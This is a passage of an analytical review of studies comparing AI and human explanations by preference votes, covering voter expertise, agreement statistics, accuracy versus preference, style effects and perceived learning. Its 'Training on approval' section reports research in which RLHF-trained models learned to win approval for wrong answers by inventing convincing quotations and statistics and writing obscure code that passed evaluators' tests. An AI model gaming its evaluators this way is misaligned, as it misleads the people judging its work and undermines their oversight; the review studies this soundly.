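The human baseline in this study was weak. The physicians were unpaid volunteers on a forum, and their answers averaged 52 words, while the chatbot's averaged 211. Physicians may write quite differently to their own patients. The clinicians who voted were also co-authors of the paper, as in the law study. The published interval, 75.0% to 81.8%, was calculated as if all 585 votes were independent, although only five people cast them. If two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would be about 12 points instead of three, which would still leave the chatbot clearly ahead.

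A more basic objection is that no patients voted. Later researchers have asked laypeople, mostly for ratings instead of votes. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and these participants also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy, as well as for liking and trust. The researchers then analyzed the texts and found that the chatbot's answers offered more validation, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up, and seemed less hurried. So clinicians weren't the only ones who preferred the chatbot's answers. Part of that preference may come from courtesies that a volunteer typing 50 words leaves out.

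In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), survey participants also favored the AI's messages, but only modestly. On a five-point scale, they rated them higher by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. About 85% were satisfied with the AI's messages and 76% with the human ones. These figures are compatible with a vote share as high as 78.6%, but they suggest that most people would have been content with either message.

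Newer models have also scored higher than physicians on health questions from Reddit. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on such questions, with replies rated on ten separate qualities. The physicians' replies scored lower than the AI's on nine of them and about the same on references to sources. But the physicians' replies were again short forum posts, so the result is better evidence about replies on Reddit than about doctors in general.

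*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that raters often found AI replies to patients' messages as good as clinicians' replies or better, but that in hospital pilots few clinicians adopted the AI drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) describes one pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Clinicians in a pilot have to decide whether to send a draft to a particular patient, and they are responsible for the consequences. Even a draft that is better than a colleague's hurried reply can be wrong about the patient's medication.

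### Knowing the subject and knowing the learner

A physicist who reads the two explanations of ice will notice the wrong temperature in B at once, but may miss that A never defines density, because a physicist fills that gap without thinking. A teacher who has taught the topic to twelve-year-olds knows that many of them confuse density with weight. A pupil can report getting lost in the second sentence, which neither adult can observe from the text alone.

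People often use "expert" for both someone who knows a subject and someone who knows how to teach it. The law professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues knew their subject and had taught it, so they were well placed to judge an office-hours answer. Many other studies recruit voters only for their knowledge of the subject.

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 freelancers to compare popular Reddit answers with answers by a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Each freelancer had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and relevant work experience, which could include teaching. Most questions came from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The freelancers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, whereas the law professors needed about 45 seconds in trial runs. The vote counts below are calculated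 from the percentages that Xu and colleagues report and the number of pairs in each field.

| Field | Experts | Votes for the AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Law | 1 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Physics | 2 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Technology | 1 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Biology | 3 | 16 of 30 | 53.3% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| History | 3 | 11 of 45 | 24.4% |

Xu and colleagues report that the AI won an average of 61.8% of the votes across fields, and call this a slight preference. This average gives each field the same weight, so the ten votes of one lawyer count as much as the 45 votes of three historians. The AI won 78 of all 145 votes, or 54%, which is too close to an even split to show any preference. The differences between fields are large, but some may reflect differences between people, since three of the seven fields had only one voter each. History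 also had the longest human answers, at 356 words on average.

The GPT-3 result is now mainly of historical interest, but the expert freelancers also wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these paragraphs with 50 comments by crowd workers who had judged OpenAI's WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the vote in 12 of the experts' comments and six of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers more often chose an answer because it was short or had specific details, which anyone can see without knowing the subject.

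This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups judged different questions and different models, and the experts' comments were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. In both groups, ease of understanding decided the vote more often than anything else, and it did so equally often. But the experts already knew the subject, so when they called an answer easy to follow, they were predicting how it would read to someone who didn't. Xu and colleagues did not check those predictions with readers new to the subject.

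To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need to show the same pairs to people with different levels of knowledge and ask them all the same question. Few have done so. Singhal and colleagues ran a small pilot using 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service. Med-PaLM 2 with web search, a general physician and a specialist each answered every question. One specialist and 11 generalists ranked the answers by usefulness. Specialists preferred the model's answer to the general physician's 65% of the time, while generalists were about evenly split. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

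Singhal and colleagues suggest that as models improve, telling them apart from people may require highly specialized voters. That may well be true, but this pilot is too small to show it. With one specialist per question, 65% is 13 out of 20 votes, with a Wilson interval of 43% to 82%. If three of those votes had gone the other way, the specialists would have been evenly split too.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) had beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compare replies by physicians and ChatGPT to real questions about medicines. Although ChatGPT's replies were longer, with a median of 186 words against 77, the physicians did better, which is the opposite of what Ayers and colleagues found. However, the evaluators recognized almost every AI reply. Even the beginner identified 69 out of 70, presumably because recognizing a chatbot's style takes no knowledge of pharmacology.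 Since people tend to mark down texts they believe are by AI, we can't tell how much of the physicians' lead came from better advice.

Another common design asks different groups of voters different questions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which six clinicians judged information quality and empathy, and 30 laypeople judged satisfaction. Both groups favored AI replies. If they had disagreed, it would have been unclear whether the difference came from medical training or from the questions.

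Asking each group only what it can judge can still make sense, as long as nobody treats the answers as a comparison of the groups. For the ice explanations, a physicist could check the statements, a teacher could say where pupils are likely to go wrong, and pupils could say where they got lost. This would give three findings instead of one percentage, and someone would still have to decide whether a clearer explanation with a small mistake is worth more than a correct one that pupils can't follow.

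### When voters disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa measures how much two voters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If two voters agree on 80% of pairs and each side wins half of the votes, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. Among the experts that Xu and colleagues hired, kappa was 0.40 in economics, about 0.5 in biology and physics, and 0.65 in history. The experts agreed less when the AI had written one of the two answers than when people had written both.

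The value of kappa depends on how chance agreement is defined. When physicians rated single answers for Singhal and colleagues, agreement was "very good", with a kappa above 0.8, on ten of 12 questions. But the researchers used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, however people answer. Suppose two raters ignore the text and each say "no problem" 95% of the time. They will agree on 90.5% of answers, which gives a kappa of 0.81. So when raters rarely report faults, a high kappa of this kind doesn't show that they noticed the same ones.

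Low agreement can also have more than one cause. Xu and colleagues stress that experts can disagree without either one failing, because people weigh the qualities of an answer differently, and they conclude that an overall score for an answer isn't meaningful. One of their examples, about why people go bald on top of the head, supports the claim about weighing. The AI named a hormone and environmental factors, while the person on Reddit called the matter unsettled and offered one theory. The expert chose the AI's answer as more complete, but another reader might reasonably have preferred the person's candor about how little is known.

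Other disagreements do involve a mistake. In another pair, one answer suggested that blood thinners break down clots, and the expert rejected it because they don't. A voter who chose that answer because it seemed to explain how clots dissolve would have been wrong. One way to tell a mistake from a difference in preference is to ask whether the voter would change the vote after learning the fact. If Ruth switches to A once she hears about the 4 °C, her original vote was an error. If she says she would correct the sentence and still give B to her younger brother, she and the physicist want explanations for different readers.

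Repeated votes can help separate lasting differences between voters from accidental votes. On SciArena, voters repeated their own choice 94% of the time, but a second expert agreed with them only 82% of the time. If each voter has a settled choice on every pair and sometimes departs from it by accident, a 94% repeat rate means that about 3% of votes are accidents. That is too few to explain the disagreement between experts, who must have had different settled choices on roughly 14% of pairs. A settled choice can still be wrong, since someone who mistakenly believes that water is densest at 0 °C will vote the same way every time.

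Differences in need should also correlate with some feature of the voters, such as age. Suppose half the voters on the ice explanations are twelve-year-olds, 80% of whom choose B, and half are chemistry students, 80% of whom choose A. Each explanation gets 50% of the votes, as it would on average if everyone tossed a coin. But two voters from the same group agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and two from different groups agree 32% of the time, whereas both figures would be 50% with coin tosses. A researcher who recorded only the votes, and not the voters' ages, would report a tie and miss that there are two audiences.

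## Whether the preferred explanation is the more accurate one

Ruth voted for explanation B, the one that gives the wrong temperature for water at its densest. Yet people who read that experts preferred an AI's answers 75% of the time may well conclude that the AI was right more often. Accuracy here means whether an answer's claims are true, checked independently of the vote, for instance against a textbook, a court decision or the result of running a program.

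Treating the preferred explanation as the more accurate one relies on the unstated assumption that voters notice errors and let them decide the vote. Ruth missed the error, and another voter might notice it but still choose B because the rest of the explanation is so much clearer.

### A hundred pairs

Suppose 100 pairs of explanations get one vote each. A physicist who hasn't seen the votes then marks every answer as correct or incorrect.

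| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Votes for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 48 |
| Only the AI's | 10 | 9 |
| Only the human's | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The AI wins 75% of the votes, even though its answer is correct in 70 pairs and the human answer in 80. In the 70 pairs where both answers are correct or both are wrong, the AI wins 56 votes, or 80%, so voters must like something about its answers other than correctness, such as style or completeness. Three quarters of the AI's votes come from these pairs, which don't show which side is more accurate.

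Sharper voters would not solve this. If they picked the correct answer in all 30 pairs where only one is correct, the AI would win ten of those pairs and lose 20. Its total would be 66 votes, which is still a clear majority for the less accurate side. For the inference to hold, voters would also have to split evenly whenever the two answers are equally correct. The AI's share would then be

50% + (AI accuracy − human accuracy) / 2

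which is 45% in this example. By the same formula, a 75% share would mean that the AI was correct 50 percentage points more often than the human, a gap that few people would read into such a headline.

The votes in the example give some information about which answer in a pair is correct. The voter's choice is correct in 79 of the 100 pairs, compared with 75 on average for a coin toss. But a student who ignored the votes and always read the human answer would have got a correct one 80 times.

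Researchers can check for this problem by marking the answers for correctness and reporting the votes separately for each row of the table, but few do. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, for example, the law professors voted "rather than grading correctness".

Markers also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which tests automatic methods of checking facts, cites an earlier study that re-examined 80 examples on which its three best methods had all disagreed with the human label. The human label was wrong in 35. These were unusually hard cases, so human labels are presumably more accurate in general. But when two good explanations differ in a single doubtful claim, a marker needs sources and time as well as expertise to check it.

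### Programmers and ChatGPT in 2023

In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) graded answers for accuracy and also collected votes. They gave the free GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. They then checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52% contained at least one error, most often because the model had misunderstood the question. The rate was 45% for popular questions and 58% for unpopular ones.

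Twelve programmers, nearly all students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on up to eight of these questions. They had 20 minutes, could search most of the web and could run the code. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

The 77% is weak evidence that errors attracted votes. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so voters who ignored correctness would still have produced a figure of about 63%. The programmers judged 56 pairs and chose ChatGPT in about 20. With so few votes, the Wilson interval for 77% runs from roughly 55% to 90%, and the difference from 63% could easily be chance.

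The programmers preferred the human answers overall and rated them higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences. So they missed many errors but still favored the human answers, which were probably more accurate. Having to rate each answer's correctness before voting, which isn't part of an ordinary vote, may have helped. They also recognized ChatGPT's answers about 81% of the time, and some may have marked them down for that reason.

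"Probably" is needed because Kabir and colleagues used the accepted human answers as part of their standard and did not report an error rate for them. People make mistakes on Stack Overflow too. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes a 2023 study of privacy questions in which 74% of the human answers and 71% of ChatGPT's were accurate.

In interviews, seven of the programmers said they had believed incorrect answers because the explanations seemed logical and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Correct answers can have these qualities too, so they don't help a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Six programmers blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors, though with only 12 people they could have detected only a strong link.

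GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated this vote with current models. More recent studies have checked AI answers to other programming questions. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) examined the responses to 200 questions from each of several computer science courses and found errors in 2.17% of them. Course questions may well be easier than those programmers post on a forum, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 52% to better models.

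*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) compares AI answers with a human baseline using quality scores from 0 to 5 rather than votes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.335, while answers typical of educators who are short of time scored 2.92. The researchers still warn that some AI answers contain inaccurate details or give away the solution.

If errors have become rarer, a vote share now contains less information about accuracy than it did in 2023. Suppose each side is wrong in only 2% of pairs. At most four pairs in 100 can have one correct and one incorrect explanation, and in the other 96 or more, voters choose for some other reason. An AI could therefore win or lose by a wide margin even if both sides were equally accurate.

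### Arena's factuality ranking

Votes and accuracy can also be compared on a much larger scale, though only between models. On July 14, 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines its visitors' votes with a fact-check of the answers. The company said votes may not always reflect whether claims are true, because checking them by hand is slow.

Arena starts with a random sample of the pairs that people voted on. Software splits each answer into single claims and keeps those verifiable on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old", but not opinions about how well the president is doing. AI search agents then look for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a wider gap counts as a stronger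 win.

Arena has checked more than two million claims in this way, from about 130,000 pairs on its main site and 40,000 on the site for models with web search. On the main site, answers contained five claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were spread at random, only about half of all five-claim answers would be free of them (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would leave more answers without any. Even so, answers in which 87% of claims are true could be as accurate as those Kabir and colleagues studied, 52% of which contained an error.

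Arena found a weak positive correlation between the models' preference scores and their factuality scores, so neither score predicts the other well. Preference scores had risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still those in the older Gemini 2.5 series.

A weak correlation between models doesn't mean that voters overlook errors. If all the leading models make about the same number of mistakes, voters could vote against every mistake they notice and the ranking would still depend mostly on other qualities. To find out how voters treat errors, one would have to count how often the more accurate answer won in individual pairs. Arena has the data for this, but the correlation it reports is between the models' overall scores.

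Arena's factuality scoring also creates some of the difference between the two rankings. An answer with 20 claims, 18 of them true, averages 90% and loses to an answer whose only claim is true, even though a reader would learn far more from the longer answer. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena calls the check "very pedantic" and says that people would prefer a short, fully true answer only when the stakes are extremely high, so it gives factuality a weight of just 25% in the combined ranking. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose on factuality, so a model could get a good factuality score by saying very little.

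Arena's result is strong evidence that votes alone are a poor measure of which model is more accurate. But none of the pairs included a human answer, so the result can't show whether voters react to a person's errors as they do to a model's.

### Explanations with no basis in fact

Some explanations are almost impossible for the reader to check. When a streaming service recommends a film and says why, the viewer can't look inside the system to see whether that was the reason. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a recommender whose reasons are on record. It might suggest *Dark Water* because the viewer has watched *Interstellar* and both are dramas.

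The researchers had a language model write explanations of these recommendations, but gave it the real reason for only one of the five versions that people later rated. For three others, they gave it only the list of films the viewer had watched. For the fifth, they gave it neither, and it made up a viewing history or a taste for some genre. Each of 216 people saw eight explanations from one version and rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how satisfied they were and how well they understood the recommendation.

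| What the language model knew | Instructions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The real reason | None | 3.12 |
| Films watched | None | 3.49 |
| Films watched | Write for a layperson | 3.49 |
| Films watched | Write for a layperson, make the system transparent | 3.57 |
| Neither | Write for a layperson, make the system transparent | 3.63 |

The version based on the real reason came last in the ratings. The highest-rated version made statements about the viewer and the system that, according to Wardatzky and colleagues, could not be factually correct. It even contained a claim that it made the system more transparent.

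Length may account for much of this. The explanations based on the real reason were each a single sentence of about 28 words, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings overall (a correlation of 0.46). Including a full paragraph based on the real reason would have separated the effect of truth from that of length. The differences between the other four versions are small.

The recommendations also came from other people's viewing data. A real customer would notice if the service praised them for watching a film they had never seen. Participants rated AI-written texts and each saw only one version, so nobody had to choose between a true explanation and a false one. The study still shows that people can be quite satisfied with an explanation that has no basis.

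Similar results exist for medicine, where an error can do more harm than one about films. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, including for validity and trustworthiness.

### Training on approval

Besides using votes to evaluate answers, developers use them to train models, and this training can widen the gap between what people prefer and what is true.

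In the example with 100 pairs, the AI wins ten of the 20 pairs in which only the human answer is correct. Suppose training corrects the AI's errors in all 20. Both answers are now correct, and the AI wins 80% of such pairs, so it gets 16 votes instead of ten. Suppose instead that training leaves the errors in place but makes them impossible to notice. Voters again decide on other qualities, and the AI again gets 16 votes. Its overall share rises to 81% in both cases, but it is correct in 90 pairs after the first change and 70 after the second. A reward model fitted to the votes scores both changes the same, so training can produce whichever is easier.

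*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this kind of training.) In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, so they could check the evaluators' judgments before and after the model's training.

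They trained the reading model once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. To imitate a hurried human check of code, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Incorrect answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
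| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The models had mainly become better at getting approval for wrong answers. After training, the reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics to support its mistakes, and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few tests they wrote themselves, which faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

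Wen and colleagues also trained models with the same method but rewarded them for being correct. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The earlier problem therefore came from the reward rather than the training method.

These were small models from 2023, and the evaluators judged one answer at a time under a tight time limit. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time. But these conditions still favored careful judgment more than the law study's quick votes did, or than Arena does, where visitors can vote as quickly as they like.

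Companies sometimes train a model specifically to win votes. After a version of Meta's Llama 4 competed on its site, Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena didn't say in that statement whether the customized version made more errors than the standard one.

Developers also use signals other than approval, and some of these can make models more accurate. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of the company's own measurements, shows that 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for the later gpt-5-thinking. The figure for o3 was 22.0%, yet o3 still led SciArena's ranking in January 2026, ahead of GPT-5. The two results aren't directly comparable, because SciArena's models all work from passages that the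 site supplies, which leaves them less room to invent claims.

### When voters punish errors

Scientists on SciArena seem to react to errors they can see. Zhao and colleagues found that they marked down answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that voters also penalized an answer when its citations didn't match the answer's reference list, which a reader can spot without knowing the subject.

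Users of the general site for models with web search were less discerning than the scientists on SciArena. *Search Arena* (2025) found that they rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and that even citations that contradicted the text had no significant effect on their votes. The paper explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. The scientists on SciArena were experts, and they may also have been more careful because they were asking about their own research. Either would help explain the difference.

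Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 133 votes that members of the public had cast on SciArena. They considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. That is a low error rate, but the reviewers relied on their own opinions and had no list of verified facts to check the votes against.

Noticing a disputed claim doesn't help if the voter is wrong about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a sample of people's conversations with AI. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. In two cases, people chose the option with the most mistakes. The sample was small, with only 12 responses that contained factual claims, but nine of those included an error.

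The preferred explanation can also be the more accurate one. The law professors preferred the AI answers and flagged them as harmful less often than their colleagues' answers, although the same people made both judgments. The physicians who compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with other physicians' answers favored the model on most questions, but found inaccurate or irrelevant content in its answers more often than in the physicians'. No one outside the voting panels checked the claims in either study, so the results don't establish which side was more accurate.

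Voters pick the more accurate answer more often when they can check the facts. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared answers by two AI systems and could read the background information for each question. They called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% interval: 59 to 82%). A language model had assigned those scores, so some of the 16 mismatches may be the model's mistakes rather than the voters'.

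## Whether the preferred explanation is the better one for its reader

Suppose someone corrects explanation B to give 4 °C as the temperature at which water is densest. Both explanations of why ice floats are now accurate, and Ruth still prefers B. Whether B is also the better explanation depends on what "better" means.

A chemistry teacher who calls an explanation better may mean that it meets professional standards, for instance that it is precise and leaves out nothing important. A reader may mean that it is clear and pleasant to read. A parent may care most about whether a child who has read it can answer a new question, such as why water pipes burst in a hard frost. Explanation A might satisfy the teacher more, explanation B might be more enjoyable, and both might prepare the child equally well for the question about pipes.

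A vote comes closer to measuring how clear and pleasant a text feels than to measuring its professional quality or how much readers learn from it. If an explanation is meant for twelve-year-olds, nobody can judge better than they can which version they enjoyed more. A vote is evidence of professional quality only if the voters know the profession's standards and apply them. As for learning, voters who have just read two explanations can only predict what a reader will be able to do later.

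### Professional standards

The best evidence that votes track professional quality comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026), a set of 30 legal tasks such as analyzing a court order or drafting a checklist for a stock purchase. *JudgmentBench* tests whether lawyers judge such work better by voting on pairs or by using a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. The test required texts whose quality was known in advance, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write them at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Their instructions defined each level by six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

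Practicing attorneys with a median of ten years' experience then judged the texts. For each task, an attorney received one text from each level and either voted on the three possible pairs or scored all three texts with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The attorneys cast 1,530 votes and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

The researchers ranked the texts in each task twice, once from the votes using the Bradley-Terry model and once from the average rubric scores. They compared both rankings with the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the right order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for a random order. With three texts, swapping two neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The vote rankings averaged 0.908, which would mean a wrong order on five or six of the 30 tasks if such swaps were the only errors. The rubric rankings averaged 0.150, little better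 than chance. Voting was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgment compared with 4.74 for rubrics.

The 0.908 is for rankings that each combine the votes of about 17 attorneys, so a single vote could be less reliable. If each attorney picked the better of two texts only 70% of the time, the majority would still be right about 96% of the time. A pair with only four voters, as in the law study, gives much weaker evidence. The rubric rankings drew on about as many attorneys, so the comparison between the two methods is fair in this respect.

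A more serious limit is that the researchers constructed the quality levels, and all six qualities rose and fell together. No attorney had to choose between a deep but confusing text and a clear but shallow one. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that rubrics might do better when there are such trade-offs, and human and AI answers often differ in this way, as they did in the Med-PaLM 2 study.

The instructions may also have produced differences in style that let attorneys recognize the level without considering the substance. To confirm that the levels were distinguishable, the researchers had GPT-5.4 choose between pairs, and it preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs. An attorney with over 30 years' experience had also reviewed the method. But the AI check used paired comparison, the same method that later recovered these differences so well, which may have given votes an advantage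 over rubrics.

Since Claude wrote every text, the result can't show whether votes reflect quality when a person wrote one of the two. The texts were also legal work products, which lawyers judged by the standards of their own practice, whereas a law professor voting on an office-hours answer has to judge what will help a beginner. *JudgmentBench* makes it more plausible that experts' votes reflect a professional standard, but it provides no evidence about what a student would learn.

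### Length, confidence and formatting

Voters may also prefer an explanation because it is longer, sounds more confident or has a neater layout. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of confidence by giving language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. Other instructions called for simple or technical language. One group of crowd workers scored the quality of each text from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was.

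Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Crowd workers also missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, judging by a sample that the researchers checked themselves. The researchers note that the correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. The instruction to write cautiously also changed more than the tone, raising the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, though the researchers excluded refusals when they compared error rates.

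The models in that study are from 2023, and people scored the texts instead of voting on them. In the law study, by contrast, a confident tone made almost no difference to the professors' votes. People who know a subject may rely less on tone, but the professors' answers and the AI's may also have been too similar in tone for an effect to show.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to change one feature of an answer at a time by having a language model make it longer, turn it into a list, add jargon, flatter the user or make it vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers, and the majority vote decided. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12), and they chose the flattering version only about half the time. Lists were an exception. Reward models scored the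 list higher in most pairs and differed from the human majority in only about 15% of them, so people must usually have chosen the list too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from existing data, where the features had not been isolated. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Yet in the rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon far less often than reward models did. One explanation is that technical terms tend to appear in well-informed answers, and voters in the ordinary pairs were rewarding the information. A simple correlation between style and votes can't separate the effect of jargon from the effect of information. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on preferences.

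Rewriting doesn't isolate features perfectly either. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues start with a sentence stating that regular exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. Their longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that this lowers cortisol. A voter may prefer the longer version for its extra information or reject it for its extra jargon.

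### Adjusting for style

Researchers who can't rewrite the texts can adjust the results instead, by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = λ₁ − λ₂ + β × d

Here p is the AI explanation's chance of winning, λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the AI and the human writer, and d is how much longer the AI explanation is. The researchers estimate β, the effect of length, from the votes, then set d to zero to predict the result for two explanations of equal length. They can add terms for lists, bold type or confident wording.

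In the law study, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with an increase of 0.634 in an explanation's log-odds of winning. Suppose an AI explanation is one standard deviation longer than its human competitor and has a 75% chance of winning, which is a log-odds of 1.10. Subtracting 0.63 for the extra length leaves about 0.46, or a 61% chance.

People disagree about which of the two numbers to report. Those who see style as a confound, a factor that distorts the comparison, would choose 61%. Anyone can pad an explanation or break it into bullet points without knowing more about ice, and a developer who trains a model to win votes may find it easier to change the style than to improve the content. A confident tone can do harm if readers then overlook mistakes, as the crowd workers did.

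Others would keep the 75% without adjusting for style, because they consider style part of explaining well. Two correct explanations of why ice floats contain much the same facts and differ mainly in their order, wording and examples. A pupil who gives up halfway through a dense paragraph misses the rest of the explanation. Adjusting for style therefore discounts some of the skill the study set out to compare. Students also receive the explanation with its actual length and layout.

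Adjusting for length can't show whether the preferred explanation is better for its reader. Longer explanations might win because they include an extra example that helps pupils understand, or because voters mistake padding for effort. The votes and word counts could be the same in both cases, so β and the adjusted share of 61% would be the same too. The adjustment removes a distortion if the extra length is padding, but it removes part of the AI's real advantage if the extra length is a helpful example.

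Researchers can test whether voters react to a feature itself by rewriting answers to change only that feature, such as turning a paragraph into a list with the same content. But even if people prefer the list, they may not understand it any better, so researchers also need to test what readers have learned.

### Feeling that one has learned

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about learning without such a test. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025), 12 university educators rated explanations of students' progress data. They rated the AI's explanations well above those by human teachers, and the paper concludes that AI can "enhance students' learning experience". But no students read the explanations, and the progress data came from simulated students.

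In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) measured how much students learned and how much they felt they had learned in two physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two class sessions. In the first session, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems, while the other tried to solve the problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for the second session. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions. After each session, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test.

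Students felt they had learned 0.56 standard deviations less after the active session than after the lecture, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. If both measures follow a bell curve, a random student from the lecture would feel they had learned more than a random student from the active session about 65% of the time, but would have the higher test score only about 37% of the time. Students were also more likely to want all their physics courses taught in the style of the lecture, so they would probably have voted for the lecture even though they learned less from it.

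In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 described the active sessions as disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues conclude that students thought they were learning more in the lecture because it was smooth, and less in the active sessions because solving problems took effort. How much students felt they had learned predicted their test scores better among those who already knew more physics. If that is true of written explanations too, votes from beginners, who most need explanations, are the least reliable.

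These students compared teaching methods, so the result applies only indirectly to comparing two short texts. It may also depend on the students. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports that medical students felt they learned more in active sessions, perhaps because experienced students are better at judging their own learning. But the Harvard result suggests a risk for votes on explanations, because an answer that asks the reader to think before giving the solution may be less pleasant but more effective than one that explains everything smoothly. In the law study, answers with more questions and guiding phrases won fewer votes.

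Students' impressions and their results can also agree. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with active classes for 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student had one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class, with a test before and after. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*.

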